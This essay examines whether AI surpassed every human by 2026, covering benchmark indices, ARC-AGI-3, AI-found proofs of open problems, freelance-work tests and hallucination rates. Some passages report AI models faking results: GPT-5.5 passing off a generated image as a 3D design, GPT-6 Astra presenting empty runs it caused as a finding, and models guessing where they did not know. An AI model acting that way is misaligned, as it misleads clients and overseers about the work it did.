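Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories, namely knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one of the nine, AA-Briefcase, models work through business projects with thousands of source files. Other AI models judge the results, partly by comparing two submissions and choosing the better one. Artificial Analysis turns the judgements into an Elo rating, the system chess players use, and fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1,000. It then converts the rating into a share of the available marks:

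share = (rating − 500) ÷ 2,000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

A rating of 1,000 on AA-Briefcase therefore earns a quarter of the marks. The test carries 15% of the index's weight, so that rating adds 3.75 points. The calculation includes no human score, so a model could rise from 1,000 to 2,000 without anyone learning whether a good business analyst would have beaten it at either rating. In June Artificial Analysis rescaled another test, GDPval-AA, to a human baseline, but that test no longer counts towards the index.

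The firm also replaces tests as models master them. In version 4.0 it dropped three that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, and the best score fell from 73 to about 50 although no model had got worse. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model scores, warns that differences between versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

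For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it used version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, under which Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by just 0.3 points and trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5. On 4 September, after changing how it sampled and graded some tests, Artificial Analysis put Astra's gain over Sol at 4 points. Five days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put it at 6. Newer tests may well be better at telling strong models apart, but an index on which the same improvement can go from negligible to large within a week is a poor way to measure how far models are from the smartest human.

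The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach to the problem of changing tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index estimates one ability number for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using all the results it can gather. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Because neighbouring generations of models share some benchmarks, the method can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, though, and two reference models fix them. Since no person has a place on the scale, a higher number shows progress but cannot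 show that a model has passed anybody.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does bring people in. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

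chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a professional needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In late 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three leading models when Musk spoke. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, largely because METR's test set had few tasks long enough to show the model's limits.

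A long horizon does not by itself mean superhuman ability, because METR measures a task's length by how long it took people who could do it. A model with a horizon of a month would complete half of the tasks that take a competent professional a month. That would have major economic effects, but the professional might be more reliable, and METR does not use the world's best programmer as its standard.

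### An exam no one person could pass

Humanity's Last Exam comes closer to expert level. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects and rejected those that existing models could answer. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the leaders with 21%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025). Google reported 37.5% without tools for Gemini 3 Pro, which was among the leading models in January 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 47.9% to 59.1% without tools for the models it compared, and 63.6% to 65.0% with tools.

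The exam has no human score for comparison. Specialists could presumably answer the questions in their own field, but very few people can both translate an ancient inscription and solve an advanced chemistry problem. The leading models therefore quite likely score higher than any individual would under exam conditions. This is some of the best evidence from general tests for the whole-person reading, although it concerns only academic questions with short answers.

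The test score is weak evidence of whether a model is smarter than any human in every field. The model gets a mark for giving an answer that a human expert already knew. It gets no extra credit for understanding the subject better than the person who wrote the question, and it loses a mark for a correct answer if the official one is wrong.

### What "humans score 100%" means on ARC-AGI-3

François Chollet's ARC puzzles test how well someone handles an unfamiliar problem. In ARC-AGI-2, the current version in January, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI had by then reported a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%.

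ARC Prize had launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March, made up of short turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," ARC Prize announced. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another.

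The human score of 100% means that people as a group could solve every game, though individuals usually could not. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had 90 minutes, one attempt at each game and a $5 bonus for each one they solved. Every game in the set was solved by at least two people, but some were much harder than others. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. Over the 25 games whose results ARC Prize published in full, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average tester would have scored 48%.

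The score also depends on efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI needed with the median for people who completed that level. It originally used the second-best player, but decided that one lucky choice at the start could distort such a strict standard. Matching the median earns 100% for the level, and a more efficient player can earn up to 115%, which can offset a weak score on another level. An overall score of 100% means playing at least as efficiently as a typical successful member of the public. At its highest effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

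There was some argument about which of Astra's two scores to believe. In the standard setup, a model loses its reasoning between moves except for what it writes in notes to itself. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that TNW's own coverage had done this, and said the fair comparison was 62.7% to 7.8%, both in the standard setup.

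The adapter score seems fairer for comparing the AI with people. A human player doesn't forget her train of thought after each move, and there is little reason to make the AI do so when its developers have built a way to prevent it. The setup alone could not have produced the result, because OpenAI found that retaining reasoning and condensing histories raised Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which is still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

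By this measure, AI took about six months to go from near zero to better than a typical person at learning simple new games. This weakens the objection that models only do well on what they have already seen. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

### Why a perfect score can only tie

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. No higher score is possible, which is a problem for using the test to judge Musk's forecast.

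Suppose a spelling champion and a bright ten-year-old both get full marks on a test of 20 common words. This doesn't show that the child spells as well as the champion, because the test had no words that only the champion could spell. Similarly, the forecast requires an AI to score higher than every person, which is impossible on a test where the best people also get the maximum score.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set of ARC puzzles, and together solved every task. OpenAI reports a score of 98.5% for Astra. That half-point lead over the better tester is too small to rank Astra above that person, let alone above everyone alive. ARC-AGI-2 contains no problem beyond human ability, because ARC Prize included only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

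A high score may not indicate broad intelligence. In competition results released on 4 December, an entry by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Its code is public and runs offline. The entry scored only a few points below Astra, but there is no reason to think it could also draft a contract or run a laboratory.

A test could avoid the ceiling by having no maximum score or by using questions that nobody had yet answered. The action counts in ARC-AGI-3 are a small step toward a test with no maximum score, since they show Astra beating the median player by a wide margin even where both finish the game. But ARC Prize compares Astra with the median player, not the quickest, and its players had never practised. To show that Astra plays these games better than any human, someone would have to recruit people who are exceptionally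 good at them.

### Models in use before their release

Public scores can lag behind what AI can do, because companies use new models before they sell them. In the spring, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public while partners used it for defensive cybersecurity, according to LMMarketCap. Anthropic reports that in prerelease testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

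A model stronger than Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore exist on 31 December without appearing in any public ranking. It would count towards the forecast, but only for abilities that outsiders can check. A restricted release doesn't show that a model is smarter than every human overall, since a company may restrict a model just because it is good at breaking into computers.

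## Problems in mathematics and computer science that no human had solved

Unsolved problems don't have the limits of tests whose answers people already know. An AI that proves something experts have tried to prove for decades has done what none of them managed. AI models did this many times in 2026, and the results are the strongest evidence for Musk's forecast.

Most of these results come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so readers needn't trust the AI or even understand its argument. They do need to check that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what mathematicians intended, because the kernel will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

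### May to September

In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In July, someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available OpenAI model, to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture before giving up. It produced a proof after one hour, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The conjecture, about 50 years old, says that if no single link in a network is the only connection between two parts, some set of loops runs along every link exactly twice.

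Later that month, during the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's Claude Fable model had disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. Under the conjecture, any polynomial map that passes a certain test of being reversible near every point can be reversed everywhere by another polynomial map. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and checking a candidate takes only algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that others had verified the result by the next morning. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Fable worked alone.

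In August an unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the attempt had unintentionally produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", but the proof came three months later.

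On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. They can, and Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* called the equations "fundamentally flawed". The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer, as it had for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI put its proof into Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that Buckmaster had also been in contact with OpenAI. De Toffoli and Duede recall a heated dispute over how to divide the credit between people and AI.

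### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the most famous of these problems in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½.

The zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by at most √x × log x ÷ (8π) once x is above a few thousand. For example, about 37.6 billion of the first trillion whole numbers are prime, and the formula limits the error to about 1.1 million.

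On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each of N points, N can't be more than 10. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to repeated zeros, and Alpöge compares finding one to differentiating a whole number.

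Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two different ideas might work together, and he guided Claude to the analogous situation in the real problem. That led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested making the chain √X lifts long for a sum over the numbers up to X, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. In his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related argument, to 16 November.

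The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. On the day of release, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Some of the checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof, which deals with the worry that a flaw in Lean's own logic had let an error through.

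Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, independently checked and confirmed the proof and a wider result about a family of related functions. He also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying assignments one by one takes up to 2^n attempts, which is more than a million for 20 variables and more than a trillion for 40.

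Cleverer methods need fewer attempts, but the known ones still took exponential time. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this is unavoidable. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case time to solve such problems is exponential. More precisely, the time needed in the worst case is at least 2^(δn) for some fixed number δ greater than zero. Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, such as 2^√n, where the exponent o(n) becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows.

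OpenAI announced such an algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own a day later. Both have Lean proofs. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and 14 million is roughly ten million words, or about a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the assignments that meet the conditions, which is a harder problem. According to a label on the paper, people understand "some parts" of it.

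Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation has no immediate practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Szeider also found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses a subexponential bound, though a weaker one than in the paper. The lack of practical use doesn't matter for Musk's forecast, because it doesn't make the theorem any easier to prove.

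### Focusing waves and invariant subspaces

OpenAI's October release also contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A wave can focus sharply at one point at one instant, but the conjecture is that this focusing is limited on average over a stretch of time. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI credits its models with the proof. They found it on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day.

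The result also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central conjectures of analysis, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. A set can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have zero area, but under the conjecture it must have the same dimension as the space around it. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

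On 2 December Anthropic released an answer to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves every point of a space while preserving addition and scaling, as a rotation does. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates and at least two dimensions, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. The problem was whether this is also true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, if the subspace must also contain all its limit points.

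*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a five-page paper signed by Claude that answers the problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. An internal Claude model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three checkers, all of which accepted it. It also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces, which matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class.

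### Checking old proofs is a different skill

AI also produced computer-checked versions of two very long human proofs. In September Anthropic published a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher had written in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents formalized it in 24 days and found mistakes in the published arguments, most of them minor.

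This work translated and repaired existing proofs. Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, and Anthropic itself says that the novelty is in the verification. The work shows thoroughness, accuracy and speed that no individual could match, since nobody can write out and check 15,000 pages of group theory in a month. But it provides little evidence about whether an AI can find an idea that no human has found.

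### P versus NP is still open

P versus NP, the best-known problem in computer science, remains unsolved. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. 3-SAT is the standard example, because finding an assignment may take far longer than checking one. "Easy" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower than that, so they don't answer the question, but they remove one reason to think that such problems are extremely hard.

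Complexity theorists disagree about how near an answer to P versus NP is. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. He stands by an old prediction in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine." Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which he considers an overreaction.

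P versus NP is still open, so AI can't yet answer every mathematical question. This doesn't count against the forecast, because no human has solved the problem either.

### From solved problems to a smarter mind

The case for Musk based on these results goes like this:

1. The best human mathematicians had tried to solve these problems and failed.
2. AI solved them.
3. So AI is a better mathematician than any human.
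4. So AI is smarter than any human.

People had tried harder to solve some of these problems than others. AI companies can try their models on thousands of open problems and announce only the ones they solve. Some of those may have been fairly easy and stayed open because few people had worked on them. This seems a reasonable concern about many of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in early October. It may even apply slightly to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because researchers who assumed it to prove other results had limited reason to spend years trying to refute it.

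It doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that people had named this challenge in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. Forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a solution soon. Their projected date was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July.

That no human had solved a problem doesn't mean that no human could. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician, has a 940-page manuscript that attempts a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he says it is far from ready. Buckmaster and his colleagues were also making progress on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes. If people were a few years from some of these answers, the AI's advantage may have been largely speed. Still, solving a problem in weeks rather than years is a large part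 of what people mean by being better at something.

### How much of the work was the AI's

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that AI alone did not solve the Riemann hypothesis, and that current AI probably couldn't have. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who knew which results mattered, had the simplified setting in mind and chose where to take it next. An ordinary user who typed "prove the Riemann hypothesis" would probably have got nothing, just as Anthropic's own attempt in August fell short.

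A good human expert with the same help probably couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis, at least not in six weeks. Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics Claude used in the later stages, so he can't have been dictating it, but he did supply ideas that the proof depended on. It's best to treat the result as joint work that neither would have completed alone, which makes it weaker evidence about Claude than its fame suggests.

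Marcus's objection is much weaker against the other results. Anthropic says that people gave no input while Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, though they edited the paper afterwards. A person presumably chose the problem, but that doesn't provide any of the ideas in the solution. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result at about the same time, which makes it less likely that a lucky hint explains Anthropic's. The cycle double cover proof apparently took one instruction to keep trying. The 3-SAT result is therefore the best evidence here of what AI can do without a brilliant partner, even though the Riemann hypothesis is far better known.

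Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used, and argues that this is central to understanding how the proof was possible. The forecast set no limit on hardware, so the amount of computing power matters less to it than to a mathematician who wants to do the same. Humans also put a lot of effort into the Riemann hypothesis, over thousands of careers and 167 years. The text behind the 3-SAT algorithm would fill a hundred novels, which is a lot for a person to write but a reasonable amount for a data centre to produce.

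Marcus also stresses that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. They did, but human mathematicians rely on libraries too, and they can also use Lean. Not every result depended on Lean in the same way. The local smoothing proof was finished a day before its Lean version, which served to confirm it. Lean probably makes long projects like the Riemann proof more manageable, because the AI can find its own mistakes without waiting for a referee.

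### What else a mathematician does

Someone can be the world's best at proving theorems without being its best mathematician, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and explain why things are true. Riemann, for example, is famous partly for a hypothesis he couldn't prove. People posed every major problem described above, so solving them didn't test whether the AI models could find important questions themselves.

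AI has shown some sign of going beyond this. Claude's August result answered a question that Anthropic hadn't asked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that the work showed AI could do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems". But noticing something valuable while pursuing a famous goal is a much smaller achievement than founding a new branch of mathematics, and none of the 2026 results shows an AI founding one.

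The complaint about understanding is more heated. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so AI hasn't really proved the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." He also quotes Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and wants the profession to put less weight on being first to a proof and more on digesting it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, fears mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding.

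The July result on the Jacobian conjecture drew a similar objection. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a mathematician named Blumberg imagines Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet inscribed "Cancer can be cured." Nobody would be satisfied with that, because people want to learn something from the answer.

These are good reasons for mathematicians to be unhappy, but they mostly concern what people gain from a proof. A chess player who wins every game is still the better player, even if she can't explain her moves and so teaches poorly. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, whether an AI had proved something would depend on how quickly people understood its argument, which would also be an odd way to judge the forecast.

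The gap in understanding may also be temporary. Marcus wrote on 22 November that the Riemann proof ran to 250,000 pages when written out and had yielded no new techniques that he knew of. Three days later, the shortened version's Lean code was less than a two-hundredth as long as the original's. Rubinstein has used AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers, although it still assumes thirteen of the steps without proof. The invariant subspace paper is only five pages long. So AI seems able to produce proofs short enough for people to read, even if the Riemann proof was too long when it appeared.

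On balance, AI is now better than any human at settling well-defined open problems. Before 2026, people had solved one of the Clay Institute's seven million-dollar problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the quarter-century since the institute listed them. AI had a central part in solving two more within eleven weeks, which no mathematician has matched in a single year. These achievements belong to several models from two companies, and a fair comparison with a single person should rest on a single model. But there is a strong case that the model that found the 3-SAT algorithm meets that standard by itself, and its work can be checked even though the model isn't public. Whether AI is the better mathematician depends on how much one values asking questions and building theories, where the best people are probably still ahead.

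### From mathematics to everything else

Marcus's argument is weakest in its last step, where he compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which changed little outside chess. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Claude Fable, which disproved the Jacobian conjecture, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about law.

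Marcus has a stronger point about checking. A computer can check a Lean proof within hours, so an AI can make a million attempts and keep the one that works. It can also train on such problems with a reliable signal of success. Yudkowsky infers that the same methods will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include a good deal of programming. But no program can certify that a contract is well negotiated or that a novel is good, and most work is more like that. An AI's record in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how well it does work that nobody can check quickly. And because AI abilities are so uneven, skill at mathematics is weaker evidence of general intelligence in an AI than in a person.

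Mathematics can contribute little on the whole-person reading. Suppose it carries 10% of the weight, and the best human mathematician scores 95 in mathematics and averages 60 in everything else, for a total of 63.5. An AI that only equalled her in mathematics would need to average more than 60 in the other fields to beat her. If it scored 100 in mathematics by proving the Riemann hypothesis, it would still need to average more than 59.4 in the others, only about half a point less.

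Someone who thinks the proof deserves far more than five points over the best human could raise the 100-point ceiling or give mathematics more weight. If the forecast is read as comparing AI with a whole person, the 2026 proofs show that the AI can compete with the cleverest people at what those people do best, but not how it compares with them at everything else.

If the forecast meant that AI would be smarter than any human in at least one field, it had come true by October, provided that solving hard open problems counts as a field. If it meant every field, the proofs can't show that it came true, because they cover only one kind of mental work. They also don't tell us much about whether AI had surpassed humans at paid work, since hardly anyone pays for proofs like the one about problems with 2^131071 variables.

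## Paid work, everyday tasks and reliability

Three months before Musk spoke at Davos, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on paid work such as floor plans, advertisements and jewellery designs. No program can certify that such work is good. The test provides the most direct evidence on Musk's forecast if the forecast is read as a claim about paid work.

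### Real freelance projects and human judges

The index consists of 240 real freelance assignments. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they span 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and game development, and total more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their total value at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

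Each project comes with a client's brief, the client's files and the work a paid professional delivered. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains how a test runs:

1. The agent receives the brief and the files. It has up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs.
2. A second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. The limit was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5.
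3. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.
4. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. In another project, which included a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 faked the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

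The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned to match people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.25%. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch a fake like the bathroom picture, and agents were still bad at operating the software needed to do that.

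### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025. GPT-5.2, one of the leading models when Musk spoke, also scored 2.5%, and his company's Grok 4 scored 2.1%. In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The first reports gave 16.1%, which covered only the 218 of 240 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the run. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

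Better models don't explain all of this rise. The July tests used stronger agent software than the earlier ones, and Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other models. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is too large to be mainly due to the setup, especially since the other two leading models scored half as much as Fable 5.2.

A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. On the other 141, the client would have been better off with the freelancer. The forecast therefore fails as a claim about paid work unless the pass mark is below half.

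The evaluators compare AI with one competent professional per project and count a tie as a success, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can beat the best human at any of this work.

But one person would also do badly on the whole index. The professionals score 100% only as a group, because each did work in their own field. A jewellery designer who also had to animate an advertisement, analyse data and build a web application would probably fail most of the projects. Nobody has tried this, but probably no one alive could complete 99 of the 240 projects to a professional standard without first spending years learning new trades. This is good evidence for the whole-person reading, and in one respect it is better than the evidence from Humanity's Last Exam, because clients had paid for this work and the exam requires only short answers.

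The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, and graded the results as they would a colleague's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the standard either.

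Epoch's test is somewhat biased against AI, because Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Still, if a person has to fix every piece of work an AI produces, the AI can't yet replace that person.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A contractor who makes up an answer is more dangerous than one who sometimes says "I don't know", because the client may not notice. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage models to make things up, because they score a wrong answer no lower than a blank one. Its own test, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 factual questions in six broad domains and penalises wrong answers.

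The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, the firm's figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

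A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 59% of the questions it did not get right. A model with that rate that got 650 of 1,000 questions right would give about 206 wrong answers and decline the other 144, so about 24% of its answers would be wrong, not 59%. A model that got only 500 right but had a rate of 4% would give 20 wrong answers and decline 480 questions, so fewer than 4% of its answers would be wrong. The first model gets more questions right, but a user can trust the second model's answers more.

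A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that always declined to answer would score 0%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a version of the leaderboard where Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 67%.

Other tests give much lower figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later 2%. The gap between these figures and 59% probably has more to do with what each test counts than with any change between the two models. AA-Omniscience excludes correct answers when it calculates its rates, so they look worse than an error rate across ordinary use.

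No human score exists for AA-Omniscience. Most people would probably get far fewer of its questions right than a frontier model, but many would admit that they didn't know. A capable AI doesn't have to guess, since Gemini 4 Argon rarely does and, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, ties with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index of ability. But the forecast requires a single AI to be smarter than any human, so Argon's caution doesn't count in GPT-6.2 Astra's favor.

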